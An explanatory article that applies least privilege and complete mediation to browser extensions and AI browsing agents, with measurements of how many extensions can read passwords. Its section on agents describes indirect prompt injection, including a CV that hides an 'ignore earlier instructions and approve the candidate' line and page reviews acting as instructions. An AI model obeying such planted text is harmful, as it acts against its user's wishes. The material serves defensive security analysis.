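# Least privilege and complete mediation in permissions for AI agents that use web browsers

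## The two principles and the browser they are applied to

Least privilege and complete mediation are design principles for computer systems in which several people or programs share stored information. Least privilege means that a program or user has only the privileges needed to complete its job. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Both principles come from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

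The principles matter for web browsers because a browser combines content from many parties with the user's logins. Two kinds of software act for the user inside it: browser extensions, which are add-on programs such as ad blockers and password managers, and browsing agents, which are AI models that read web pages and click, type and navigate to carry out a task the user has described. Once the browser gives an extension access to a page, the extension can read and change everything on it without further checks, which violates both principles. Whether browsing agents' permissions violate them in the same way depends on exactly what the principles require and which things a browser keeps separate.

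### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind computers that many people used at once. In their opening example, an airline reservation agent may make bookings, and may cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that printout from the reservation agent, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. In the tutorial's section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they pictured enforcement of such rules as a wall around each object that needs separate protection, with a guarded door. The guard checks that something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows. Everything behind one wall gets the same protection, just as whoever has the combination to a vault can take any of the diamonds in it.

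Systems of the time differed in how finely they could control access. Some had no protection at all. What Saltzer and Schroeder called "all-or-nothing systems" isolated users from one another and sometimes added a public library equally accessible to every user, so a user had either full use of an item or none. Most of the first commercial time-sharing services worked this way. More elaborate systems gave each file a list of authorized users and separated permission to read from permission to write. A few let owners program their own rules, such as allowing access only on weekdays between nine and four, or allowing access to the average of some figures but not to any single figure.

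When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. The goal is difficult because a designer has to show that no unauthorized use can happen, which means anticipating every threat. They instead offered eight principles drawn from experience.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines least privilege as the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to honest programs as much as to hostile ones. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The paper applies the idea to people as well. A user with access to very valuable information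 might sign in under a second identity, without that access, to do unrelated work.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined complete mediation as the rule that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered it the main support of the whole protection system and wanted it to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, because it cannot check authority without knowing who is asking. They also concluded that designers should distrust any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because if someone's authority changes, the system must find and update every remembered result.

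That second point is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose an owner withdraws a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file holds sensitive data, but cutting off access immediately may wreck the user's work. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) raised the same question about permissions that change after a program has opened a file. He wrote that ignoring the change is efficient but risky where processes run for a long time.

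In a later textbook, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) wrote that before a system acts on a request, it must reliably check that the requester is who it claims to be, that the request is the one the requester actually made, and that a proper authority has permitted the action.

Two more of the eight principles matter for browsers. Fail-safe defaults means that access is denied unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that an error in a rule meant to grant access usually causes a refusal, which people soon notice, while an error in a rule meant to exclude someone tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Psychological acceptability means that the controls are easy enough for people to routinely use them correctly. Users who have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language will make errors.

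This last principle is in tension with the other three, since finer permissions and more checks can mean more decisions for the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems for AI agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. A design that asks the user to approve every access may therefore end up with broader permissions than one that asks less often.

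Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, and held that the designer should review that part of the system until he has accounted for the trouble or found it unimportant. Showing that an extension or an agent violates a principle is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigation must still find evidence of harm or of how easily harm could occur.

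Smith counted least privilege among the principles that still thrive, and found that almost every security textbook recognizes it. He called complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. This objection seems weaker inside a browser, where one program builds the page and runs the code that touches it, and so can check each access. The objection becomes somewhat stronger once a request leaves the browser, because the website's server receives the request without the user's reasons for it.

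### An access as four items

It helps to write an access as four items:

(who, operation, object, when)

The first item is the program or person asking, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal and treat as the unit of accountability. The operation is the form of access, such as reading or writing, and the object is the thing accessed. The fourth item corresponds to the environmental conditions in the access control guidance that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute. Under that guidance, a decision depends on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes on these conditions. Of these conditions, time matters most here.

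Let N be the set of accesses that a job needs, and let G be the set that the system has granted to the program doing it. Least privilege then reads

G = N

and complete mediation reads: for every attempted access *a*, the system tests whether *a* belongs to G at the moment of the attempt, and blocks *a* if it does not.

If G lacks something in N, the job fails and someone complains, but if G contains more than N, the job runs normally and the surplus shows only when an error or an attacker uses it. The surplus can be in any of the items. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a mathematical routine shared by several programs, which need to read and execute it but never write to it. One extra bit in the hardware is enough to withhold write permission. A grant can also cover the right objects and operations but last longer than the job.

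Neither condition implies the other. A guard may check every access against a G that contains everything, so that complete mediation holds but protects nothing. Or someone may write down a narrow G that no mechanism enforces. The checks also depend on how the grant is written, because a check can distinguish only those accesses that the grant describes separately. If the smallest object a grant can name is a whole file, the system cannot refuse access to one line of it while allowing the rest.

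### The confused deputy

Some failures occur even when a system checks every access. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, gives the standard example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the request and, because the compiler had its licence, let it overwrite the billing records.

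In the notation above, the request was (compiler, write, BILL, now). The operating system checked it, and it was within G. The licence violated least privilege because it covered the whole directory, while the compiler only needed to write to STAT to keep statistics. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the billing file, but the problem would have remained, because the customer could have named STAT instead and the compiler needs to write there. Hardy notes that this file needs protection too.

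He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the authority of its licence to write the statistics and the authority of the customer who ran it to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which it was using. The case can also be read as a failure of complete mediation in the strict sense Saltzer and Schroeder gave the term in 1975. They called for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, but here the system identified only the compiler, even though the customer had chosen the file.

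The Tymshare staff first added a system call that let a program state which authority it was acting under. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to write to BILL has no such token to give. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another, with no check that the authority was meant for that object.

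### A checkout page

An invented web page is the example throughout. A customer has signed in to a shop at https://shop.example, put one item in the basket and opened the checkout page. The page has six parts.

| Part of the page | Where its content comes from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Address fields | The customer | https://shop.example |
| Card field | The customer | https://shop.example |
| Order button | The shop | https://shop.example |
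| Account settings (email, password, saved addresses) | The shop and the customer | https://shop.example |
| Customer reviews | Other customers, whom the user does not know | https://shop.example |
| Advertisement frame | An advertiser | https://ads.example |

Real pages are more complex than the example. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites figures that put third parties on 92% of web pages, with 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. Many shops also embed the payment form as a frame from a payment company, but the example keeps the card field in the shop's own document for simplicity.

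When the page loads, the browser builds a tree of the page's elements, called the DOM (document object model). The card field and the order button are both elements in this tree. Scripts, the small programs that come with a page, can use the DOM to read what the customer has typed into a field, change the text of a review or click a button.

The same-origin policy stops the advertiser's script from reading the card number. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. The shop's checkout and help pages share an origin, but http://shop.example has a different one because its scheme differs, as does https://www.shop.example because its host differs. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the browser checks access. The browser labels the environment in which a script runs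 with the origin of the script's page, and labels each piece of page data with the origin of the page it belongs to. When the script requests the data, the browser compares the labels and approves the request only if they are identical. A script in the advertisement frame is labelled with the origin of ads.example and the card field with that of shop.example, so the browser denies the script access to the card number.

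The policy has deliberate gaps. One origin may display another's content in a frame but generally may not read it. It may also send information to another origin, since a browser that blocked this could not follow links. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* describes the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with "the user's session with honest web sites".

The browser does not isolate parts of a single origin from one another. If the shop's page loads a script from an analytics company, the browser runs that script with all the privileges of the shop's page, so the script can read the card field as well as the customer reviews. Barth advises against giving a privilege to one part of an origin and withholding it from another, because the part without the privilege can usually get it from the part that has it. Sharing between origins is therefore something like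 the controlled sharing in the more elaborate systems of 1975, while access within an origin is all-or-nothing.

The reviews are harmless to a browser if they are plain text, which cannot run. But if the shop lets a reviewer post a script, the script runs with the shop's full authority. Web developers call this cross-site scripting and prevent it by stripping executable code from what strangers submit.

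A signed-in session is the state in the browser that marks its requests as coming from the user. This state includes small stored identifiers called cookies. When the customer presses the order button, the browser sends a request with the shop's cookies to an action endpoint, the part of the shop's server that carries out the purchase. The browser keeps such cookies for every site where the user has signed in, so it has the power to act as the user on all of them, which we can call session authority.

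Session authority can make the browser itself a confused deputy. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, calls cross-site request forgery the web's best-known instance of Hardy's problem. In this attack, another site writes the target and contents of a request, and the browser attaches the user's cookies to it. Servers usually defend against this by tying each request to the page that legitimately produces it, so a forged order would fail because it did not come from the shop's own form.

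### Programs that act for the user

An extension gets access to pages through a host permission, which covers either specific websites or all of them. To do its job, an extension often has to cross the boundaries that the same-origin policy sets. A password manager, for instance, has to find and fill login fields on sites that its maker does not run.

A browsing agent works in a loop. According to Hossen, at each step the software around the model converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns an action such as a click or text to type, and the software executes it in the browser. Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome are commercial examples. The model may receive a screenshot, or text derived from the DOM with each element numbered so that the model can refer to it in its next action. Iqbal points out that the boundaries between parties disappear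 in either form: once the software has turned the page into text, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. The agent also keeps a history of what it has read, so material from one page can still be available to it on the next.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone places text where a model will read it and so leads the model to do something its user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. He attributes the weakness to the way language models predict the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He therefore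 calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". On the checkout page, a review that the browser treats as inert text may act as an instruction once an agent reads it.

Agents also make the set N hard to write down, because it changes from task to task. To order the item in the basket and have it sent to the customer's home, the agent needs to read the basket and the total, fill in the address and card fields, and press the order button once. It does not need the account settings, the reviews or the advertisement. A person could write this list in a minute, but the next request may be to change the password or summarize the reviews, and the lists for those tasks have little in common with the first.

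An ordinary program has a fixed job, so its developer can work out once what it requires. A language model can carry out so many different functions that it "represents all possible programs at once", according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). A permission fixed in advance for a general-purpose agent would have to cover every task its user might set, which on the checkout page means nearly everything. The alternative is to work out N separately for each task. The paper mentions that such a policy could be inferred from the user's prompt or written by an organization's administrators. Inference has to produce an exact list of accesses from a sentence or two of ordinary language, and administrators have to write their rules before they know what the user will ask.

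## How extension permissions work and where they breach the principles

An extension's needs are easier to list than an agent's. For example, a hypothetical extension that flags suspicious customer reviews on shop.example has to read the reviews on the checkout page and label some of them, but it does not need access to the card field or the order button. The browser's permission system cannot limit the extension to what it needs.

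### From the manifest to the page

Every extension contains a file called manifest.json, in which the developer declares the access the extension wants. Part of the review checker's manifest might look like this:

```
"permissions": ["storage"],
"host_permissions": ["https://shop.example/*"],
"content_scripts": [
  { "matches": ["https://shop.example/*"], "js": ["reviews.js"] }
]
```

The entry under "permissions" is an API permission, which lets the extension use a particular browser function, in this case storage for its settings. The entry under "host_permissions" specifies the website the extension may work on. The last entry declares a content script, a JavaScript file that the browser runs inside every page whose address matches the pattern. The asterisk stands for any path, so both patterns cover every page on the shop's website.

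Besides running scripts in a site's pages, a host permission lets an extension send requests to the site, monitor and redirect network traffic, and read cookies, according to Google's *Declare permissions*. Reading cookies also requires an API permission, according to Mozilla's *host_permissions*. The extension's requests can carry the user's login, so a host permission includes session authority over the sites it covers. *Impact of extension privileges* (2022) gives the example of an extension that downloads all of a signed-in user's Gmail messages, or sends one in the user's name, without showing anything on the screen.

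When a user installs an extension, the browser shows a permission prompt based on the extension's manifest. According to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, Chrome warns that an extension requesting access to a single site can "Read and change your data on" that site, and that one requesting access to all sites can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". The storage permission produces no warning because Chromium's *Extension Permissions* classes it as relatively harmless. Mozilla's *About permission request messages for Firefox extensions* explains more explicitly that site access covers data the user types into pages, including usernames and passwords. Chrome lists the requested sites at installation, Firefox has done so for current-format extensions since version 127, and Safari leaves them out of the install prompt.

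Once the user accepts, Chrome gives the extension access to every site it requested. From then on, when a page loads, the browser compares its address with the declared patterns and runs the content script if they match. According to Google's *Content scripts*, an extension can also register scripts while it is running or inject one in response to an event, such as a click on its icon. To inject a script this way, it needs either a host permission or temporary access to the current tab.

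### A separate environment and a shared page

By default, a content script runs in what Google's documentation calls an isolated world, a JavaScript environment of its own, so its variables do not mix with those of the page's scripts or of other extensions. The content script and the page's scripts still work on the same DOM. *Exposing and Addressing Security Vulnerabilities in Browser Text Input Fields* (Nayak, Khandelwal and Fawaz, 2023) describes the arrangement less precisely, stating that content scripts run in the context of the web page with no security boundary between the two.

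Google illustrates this with a page that contains one button. The page's script and the extension's script each attach a name to the button and set up a greeting that appears when the user clicks it. A click produces both greetings, each with its own name, because the scripts can access the same button but can't overwrite each other's variables.

The separation does little to protect the page from the extension. Mozilla's *Share objects with page scripts* describes it as a defence against hostile web pages, which might otherwise tamper with a more privileged program. A developer can also choose to run a content script in the page's own environment.

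On the checkout page, the review checker's script can read the reviews, as well as the address and card number as the customer types them. It can change the displayed total, replace one field with another or press the order button. It can also read passwords. The dots on the screen hide a password from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but Nayak and colleagues point out that a script can read the field's value as plain text.

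### The two breaches

Nayak and colleagues argue that this design violates both principles. An extension that the browser has admitted to a page can use every element on it, which is more than its function requires, so the design breaches least privilege. The browser does not check later accesses to those elements, so the design also breaches complete mediation. For the review checker on the checkout page, the needed and granted accesses are:

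N = {(checker, read, reviews), (checker, write, labels)}

G = {(checker, any operation, any element of the page)}

The extension has far more access than it needs, including access to the most valuable things on the page. This is true even if the developer is honest, and the extra access becomes dangerous if someone buys the extension, breaks into the developer's account or finds a bug in the script.

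Whether the browser breaches complete mediation depends on what counts as an object. The browser checks access to the page by comparing its address with the grant before running the script, but it does not separately check access to the card field. Treating the field as the object seems right here, since a card number and a public review need different protection. A customer may also type the card number ten minutes after the page loads, and the script can read it because of the decision made at loading. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. More frequent checks alone would not help, because the present G contains the whole page and every check would succeed.

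Browsers can use frames to enforce a boundary inside what looks to the user like a single page. The advertiser's frame has its own DOM, and its script cannot reach the card field that the review checker's script can read. Nayak and colleagues use this contrast to show that extensions lack a restriction that already applies to embedded content.

The boundary around a frame also offers some protection against extensions, depending on which sites they can access. Suppose the shop moves its card field into a frame from a payment company at pay.example. An extension with access only to shop.example can no longer read the card number, but one with access to all sites still can, because its developer can set a content script to run in every frame whose address matches the script's pattern. Even the extension limited to shop.example could replace the payment frame with a look-alike form, since the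 frame is an element of the shop's page.

### What "all-or-nothing" covers

Papers on extensions use "all-or-nothing" to mean different things. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, apply it to installation, where the user must accept all the permissions an extension requires or do without the extension. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Chrome Extensions*, apply it to origins, where an extension that has permission for an origin can use almost everything there.

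Google's *User controls for host permissions* explains that, since version 70, Chrome has let users restrict an extension to chosen sites or to pages where they click its icon. A click gives the extension temporary access to the current site. Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026) recommends the on-click setting as the safest. By default, however, an extension still gets access to everything it requested, so users have to find these controls themselves.

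Within a page, no setting is narrower than the whole page. The table compares Chrome's narrowest choices with what the review checker needs.

| Part of the access | Narrowest choice in Chrome | What the review checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Reading and changing together | Reading reviews and adding labels |
| Object, under a host permission | One host, with all its pages | The reviews |
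| Object, for a declared content script | Pages whose address fits a path, with all their elements | The reviews |
| Time | Temporary access after a click | While the customer reads the reviews |

The two rows about objects differ because Chrome treats paths differently in content scripts and host permissions. A content script's pattern can name a path, so a developer can keep a script off the checkout page. A host permission must also include a path, but Chrome ignores it. For example, in the sample code in Google's *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024), an extension waits until the user reaches a shop's /checkout page and then requests access. A user who clicks "Allow" in the extensions menu gives it lasting access to the whole site.

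Even limiting a content script to certain paths gives weak protection. Liu and colleagues note that a content script can send requests to the origin of the page it runs in, and that these requests carry the user's cookies. A script confined to the shop's product pages could therefore request the account page in the background and read the reply.

Developers who want less access sometimes cannot request it. In *Remove the "Read and change all your data on all websites" permission*, Korovko (2023) asked Google's extension forum how to keep only the "read" part of a permission. Oliver Dunk of Google's developer relations team replied that calling the access read-only would be inaccurate, because the permissions in Korovko's manifest would let the extension redirect some of a page's requests. The manifest did allow this, but host permissions have no read-only version that Korovko could have requested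 instead.

### Permissions that extensions never use

Where the system does offer narrower choices, many developers ask for more than they use. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded 170,927 items from the Chrome Web Store in December 2019, of which 136,018 were extensions and the rest were apps and themes. They counted an extension as over-privileged if its manifest declared a permission but its code never called the corresponding browser function.

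The paper's main result is that 39.8% of the analysed extensions complied with the spirit of least privilege, though its table gives 40.8% for browser extensions and an earlier passage gives 37.8%. Including apps and themes raises the share to 48.3%. By any of the three figures for browser extensions alone, about six in ten held at least one permission they did not appear to use. Cookies were a common case. Of the 18,991 browser extensions that asked for access to cookies, 12,174 never used it in their code.

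The study does not measure how much unneeded access extensions have within a page. It automatically counted extensions that asked only for access to websites as compliant, so the review checker would have passed even with access to every site, provided it asked for no browser functions. The method can also wrongly count extensions as non-compliant, because it analyzes code without running it and can miss disguised calls that use a permission. The 39.8% is best read as evidence about how developers choose among the available permissions.

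Developers have a reason to request more permissions than their extensions need. Chrome warns users when an update needs new permissions, but not when an update starts using a permission the extension already holds. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that some developers request permissions early to avoid a later warning. Even a permission that the current code doesn't use is therefore a risk to the user.

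### Sensitivity levels for page elements

A decade before that study, Liu and colleagues had traced the problem to the assumption by Chrome's designers that extensions would be honest but possibly buggy, and that attacks would come from websites. The designers therefore split each extension into a content script, which interacts with web pages, and a core, which runs in a separate process and holds most of the privileges. A malicious page that took over the content script would gain little. This split does not help when the extension itself is malicious, because the two parts can cooperate.

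Liu and colleagues built such an extension and used it to send spam from a user's email account, flood a website with requests and capture a bank password. They also examined the 30 most popular extensions and judged 19 of them over-privileged. One cause was that Chrome's permission to read text on any page also let an extension communicate with every site. A translation extension, for example, has to read text on any page but only needs to send that text to its translation service.

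Their remedy had two parts. They divided the permission, so that a developer would ask separately to inject scripts into pages and to exchange data with outside sites. They also gave the elements of a page three levels of sensitivity:

- High, for password fields and hidden fields, and for elements whose name and content both match a known kind of personal data
- Medium, for elements whose name alone suggests personal data, such as a username
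- Low, for everything else

Each content script would also have a level, which the user approved at installation. When a script tried to read an element above its level, the browser returned asterisks instead of the real value so that the extension would keep working. The browser ignored attempts to change such an element. The levels apply least privilege by making G smaller, and the test at each element applies complete mediation by enforcing G.

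Liu and colleagues built this into a working version of Chrome. Their password-stealing extension then received asterisks instead of passwords, while a real translation extension still translated pages. Websites did not have to change, because a helper extension labelled the elements based on their names and formats.

On the checkout page, the review checker would have the low permission level and could read all the reviews. The card field would be safe only if the helper labelled it correctly. Card fields are often ordinary text fields, so the helper would have to recognize them by name, and a shop that used an unusual name would leave its card field exposed. The levels also do little to protect the order button, because they rank elements by the information they hold and the button holds nothing secret. The harm comes from what the shop's server does after the button is pressed.

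### Manifest V3 and later changes

In December 2020 Google introduced Manifest V3, a version of the manifest format with stricter rules for extensions. Under the previous version, an extension that had passed the store's review could download code from a server and run it on the user's pages. Manifest V3 requires all of an extension's code to be in the package that reviewers see, and it bans the JavaScript function eval, which runs text as a program. Google also added a way to change network requests through rules that the developer declares. Nayak and colleagues write that the older interface, webRequest, was discontinued, but Google's current documentation still lists it for monitoring and controlling requests.

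Manifest V3 did not change what a content script can do on a page, which is Nayak and colleagues' central complaint about it. The ban on downloaded code leaves this gap open because an extension can keep all its code in the package and fetch only a short string naming the element to read, as their test extension did. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues also expected excess permissions to persist, because an extension that changes a page's background colour could still request the user's browsing history.

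No browser appears to have introduced permissions for individual fields since then. The narrowest access described in Google's and Mozilla's documentation is still by site or page address. At a 2025 meeting of browser developers in Berlin, the Chrome team reported that it was not changing default permissions and was working to make existing controls easier to use, according to notes published through the W3C extensions group. W3C's *DRAFT WebExtensions Working Group Charter* (2026) does include ways to "restrict extensions from interacting with web pages" in the group's proposed scope, which would allow work on field permissions but does not commit any browser to adding them.

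Another idea is to let websites restrict extensions. *Sensitive page header* (OpenLocationServices, 2018) proposed that a bank could mark a page as sensitive to keep extensions off it unless the user overrode the mark. The first person to reply asked how to prevent sites from abusing this. A shop could, for instance, mark every page as sensitive to shut out ad blockers. The mark would also apply to whole pages, so it would block the review checker completely instead of limiting it to the reviews.

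### Password managers and Google's reply

Some extensions, such as password managers, need broad access. An ad blocker has to search whole pages because, according to a reply to xswordsmanx on Mozilla's support forum, neither the extension nor Firefox can detect what a page contains until it has loaded. *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016), written from inside the Adblock Plus project, adds that most useful extensions request this kind of access. On this view, finer permissions would break popular tools or show users too many prompts.

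The objection holds for the extensions it names, but not for others. For a password manager, N includes password fields, so granting access to them is consistent with least privilege, but this does not justify granting the review checker the same access. An ad blocker needs to examine and remove elements across the page, but it does not need to read what the user types into them. A browser could withhold typed values from it with little effect on ad blocking. Nothing in the permission system currently does this, and according to the Adblock Plus post, only the developers' good conduct keeps their extension from collecting such data.

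Even password managers may not need all the access they have. Nayak and colleagues wrote a library that lets a website hide the real contents of a field from other scripts. With this library, password managers could still fill in passwords but could no longer read and save them automatically, so users would also have to type each new password into the manager. Saving a password requires reading the field, but filling one in requires writing to it, so a write-only permission would preserve filling, the more frequently used function. Nayak and colleagues also suggest that a browser could reserve password fields for extensions the user trusts. This would protect users from the review checker, though a compromised password manager would still have full access.

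A browser can also keep a secret out of the DOM. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes an experimental addition to Firefox for FIDO2, a standard for signing in with a security device. The browser opens a confidential channel between the device and the website's server, which keeps the sensitive values out of the page's DOM and hidden from all extensions. The change to each server takes two or three lines of code. Such a channel suits sign-in better than the checkout page's address fields, which the customer has to see and edit.

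According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *From ********* to EZacces$!*, Google told the researchers that it was looking into the matter but did not consider it a security flaw, especially if an extension's permissions are configured correctly. Fawaz thought browsers probably work this way on purpose, so that password managers can function.

Google's position is reasonable if a security flaw means a way around the rules. The extension does what its permission allows, and the install prompt warned the user that it could read and change data on the site. But Google's reference to correct configuration is weak, because no configuration lets the review checker read the reviews without also letting it read the card number. The user can only limit it to one shop or have it run only after a click. Chromium, Google's own browser project, holds websites to a stricter standard when they request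 powerful browser features. Its *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features* states that users should not have to grant more access than their goals require.

Whether the breach matters in practice depends on how many websites leave sensitive fields readable and how many extensions can read them. When the university reported the work, Fawaz said that such theft was not happening but that nothing was preventing it.

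## What was measured about extensions and password fields

Nayak and colleagues tested whether an extension could read passwords on the login pages of popular websites. They also examined the extensions in the Chrome Web Store to see which had enough access to do this and which did it. Their 2023 preprint gives the fullest account. The peer-reviewed version, *Experimental Security Analysis of Sensitive Data Access by Browser Extensions* (Nayak, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024), reports most of the same numbers and looks more closely at the suspicious extensions.

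### Login pages

The researchers took the 10,000 most popular domains from the 2 February 2023 version of Tranco, a public ranking of websites. An automated browser looked for a login button on each home page. If it found none, it searched the web for the site's login page and tried the first five results. It then typed an invented username and password, and a test extension installed in the same browser tried to read them.

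| Result | Websites |
|---|---|
| Domains tested | 10,000 |
| Login page found | 8,410 |
| Password field found | 7,140 |
| Extension could read the password | 7,140 |
| Password also appeared in the page source | about 1,100 |

The other 1,270 pages had a username or email field but no password field. Some sites show a password field only after they recognize a registered address, and some of the pages turned out not to be login pages.

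Scripts can read password fields by default, so the 100% result means that none of these sites hid passwords. In a set of case studies, Nayak and colleagues found that Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America masked Social Security numbers, which meant that an extension reading the field got only asterisks. The researchers' test extension could still get the number by replacing the masked field with an ordinary one. IRS.gov and Capital One did not mask the numbers, and neither Google nor Amazon protected card numbers. The card field on the checkout page would probably be just as exposed in a real shop, although the case studies covered only a few sites and were left out of the 2024 version.

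The 1,100 sites in the last row, including Gmail and Cloudflare, make up about 15% of those with password fields. Their own code copied the password into the page's HTML at every keystroke. According to Nayak and colleagues, Google replied that it did not consider this a serious vulnerability. Google's view seems fair for an extension that can read the field anyway, but software that copies a page's whole HTML for an unrelated purpose would also copy the password.

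### Extensions that could read passwords

The researchers read the manifests of extensions in the Chrome Web Store. They counted an extension as able to read every page if it asked for the "scripting" permission, which lets it inject scripts, or declared a content script for all sites. 17,300 extensions (12.5%) met this test, including Adblock Plus and the shopping tool Honey, each with more than 10 million users. Another count found that 46,400 (33.6%) asked to run a content script on at least one website, and 76,300 (55.2%) asked for neither kind of access.

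These percentages do not match the 160,000 extensions that Nayak and colleagues report downloading. Dividing each count by its percentage gives nearly the same smaller total:

17,300 / 0.125 ≈ 138,400

46,400 / 0.336 ≈ 138,100

76,300 / 0.552 ≈ 138,200

The base must therefore be about 138,000. The 17,300 extensions would be only 10.8% of 160,000, and neither version explains the difference between the two totals. The larger total may include themes and apps, which made up a fifth of the items Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded in 2019. That may not fully explain the difference, since *Arcanum* (Xie, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports only 118,655 extensions in August 2022 and 114,714 a year later.

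The test for "able to read every page" is also approximate. It counts too many extensions because the scripting permission alone does not give access to any site. It misses others because extensions in the older Manifest V2 format could inject scripts without that permission. Xie and colleagues found that 41% of extensions still used that format in August 2023.

A separate count in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* gave almost the same result. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues collected 101,414 extensions in August and September 2022 and found that 12,576 of them (12.4%) could run scripts on any page. Of these, 55 had at least half a million users. Roughly one extension in eight therefore seems a sound estimate, though both groups relied on manifests and may share some errors.

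Gautam and colleagues also counted extensions that could get passwords without accessing the page. When a user submits a login form, the browser builds a request containing the password, and 4,169 extensions could read the contents of any such request. Of these, 1,410 could not run scripts on every page. Together with the 12,576 that could, this makes about 14,000 extensions able to capture a password on any site.

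The abstract of the 2024 paper instead puts the number of extensions with permission to access sensitive fields at 28,000. In the body, 28,000 is the number left after a search for code that selects input fields, and the number with permission to read every page is still 17,300.

### Extensions that did read passwords

After that code search, the researchers tested which extensions actually read passwords. They ran each of the 28,000 extensions in Chrome, opened the login pages of Facebook and Citibank, and typed a unique string into the password field. They flagged 190 extensions because the string appeared in one of their variables. Of these, 12 had more than 10,000 downloads and three had more than 100,000.

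An extension can store a password in a variable without being malicious. Password managers have to do this, and some of the 190 were password managers. Others seem to have collected passwords along with everything else on the page. Remote Torrent Adder, for example, which had over 40,000 downloads, stored the contents of input fields, including passwords. Such an extension may never send the password anywhere, but it probably doesn't need the password to do its job.

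The figure of 190 also probably undercounts the extensions that read passwords. The method missed extensions that selected fields in unusual ways, recorded keystrokes instead of reading the field, used a value without storing it, or waited before acting. It also covered only two websites.

For the 2024 version, Nayak and colleagues also examined what the 190 extensions did with the passwords. They built a tool in which a language model reads an extension's code and answers questions about it, such as whether the extension sends the password to an outside server. They first tested the tool on 170 of Google's sample extensions, and it described 88.7% of them correctly. It then flagged 12 of the 190 extensions as suspicious. The researchers checked these 12 by hand and confirmed that one sent usernames and passwords to an external server in plain text. That extension tracks its users' daily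 activity, and its privacy disclosures mention collecting authentication information.

The evidence narrows from 17,300 extensions that could read passwords everywhere, to 190 that stored a password in a test, to one that sent passwords away. The last number is a minimum, because the tool's accuracy on harmless samples is weak evidence of how many thefts it would miss. Even one such extension seems to conflict with Fawaz's statement, in the article by University of Wisconsin–Madison, that such theft was not happening. In an earlier case, in 2017, attackers took over eight extensions with a combined 4.8 million users and used them to steal login credentials, according to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*.

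Xie and colleagues measured what extensions do with page content in general, using a version of Chromium they had modified to track marked personal data through the browser. They ran 113,099 extensions on seven sites, including Gmail, Amazon and PayPal, using test accounts with invented data. Each extension ran for 60 seconds, and nobody clicked anything. The study found that 3,028 extensions, or 2.7%, sent or stored sensitive data, most often the page's address. A smaller group of 202 took content from within the page, and 49 of those took card details such as the last four digits and expiry date. Thirty copied the whole HTML, which on a login page like Gmail's would have included the password.

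The tests used pages that a user sees after signing in, so these numbers don't measure password theft. Xie and colleagues could not determine why an extension collected data, and they say the purpose may often be harmless.

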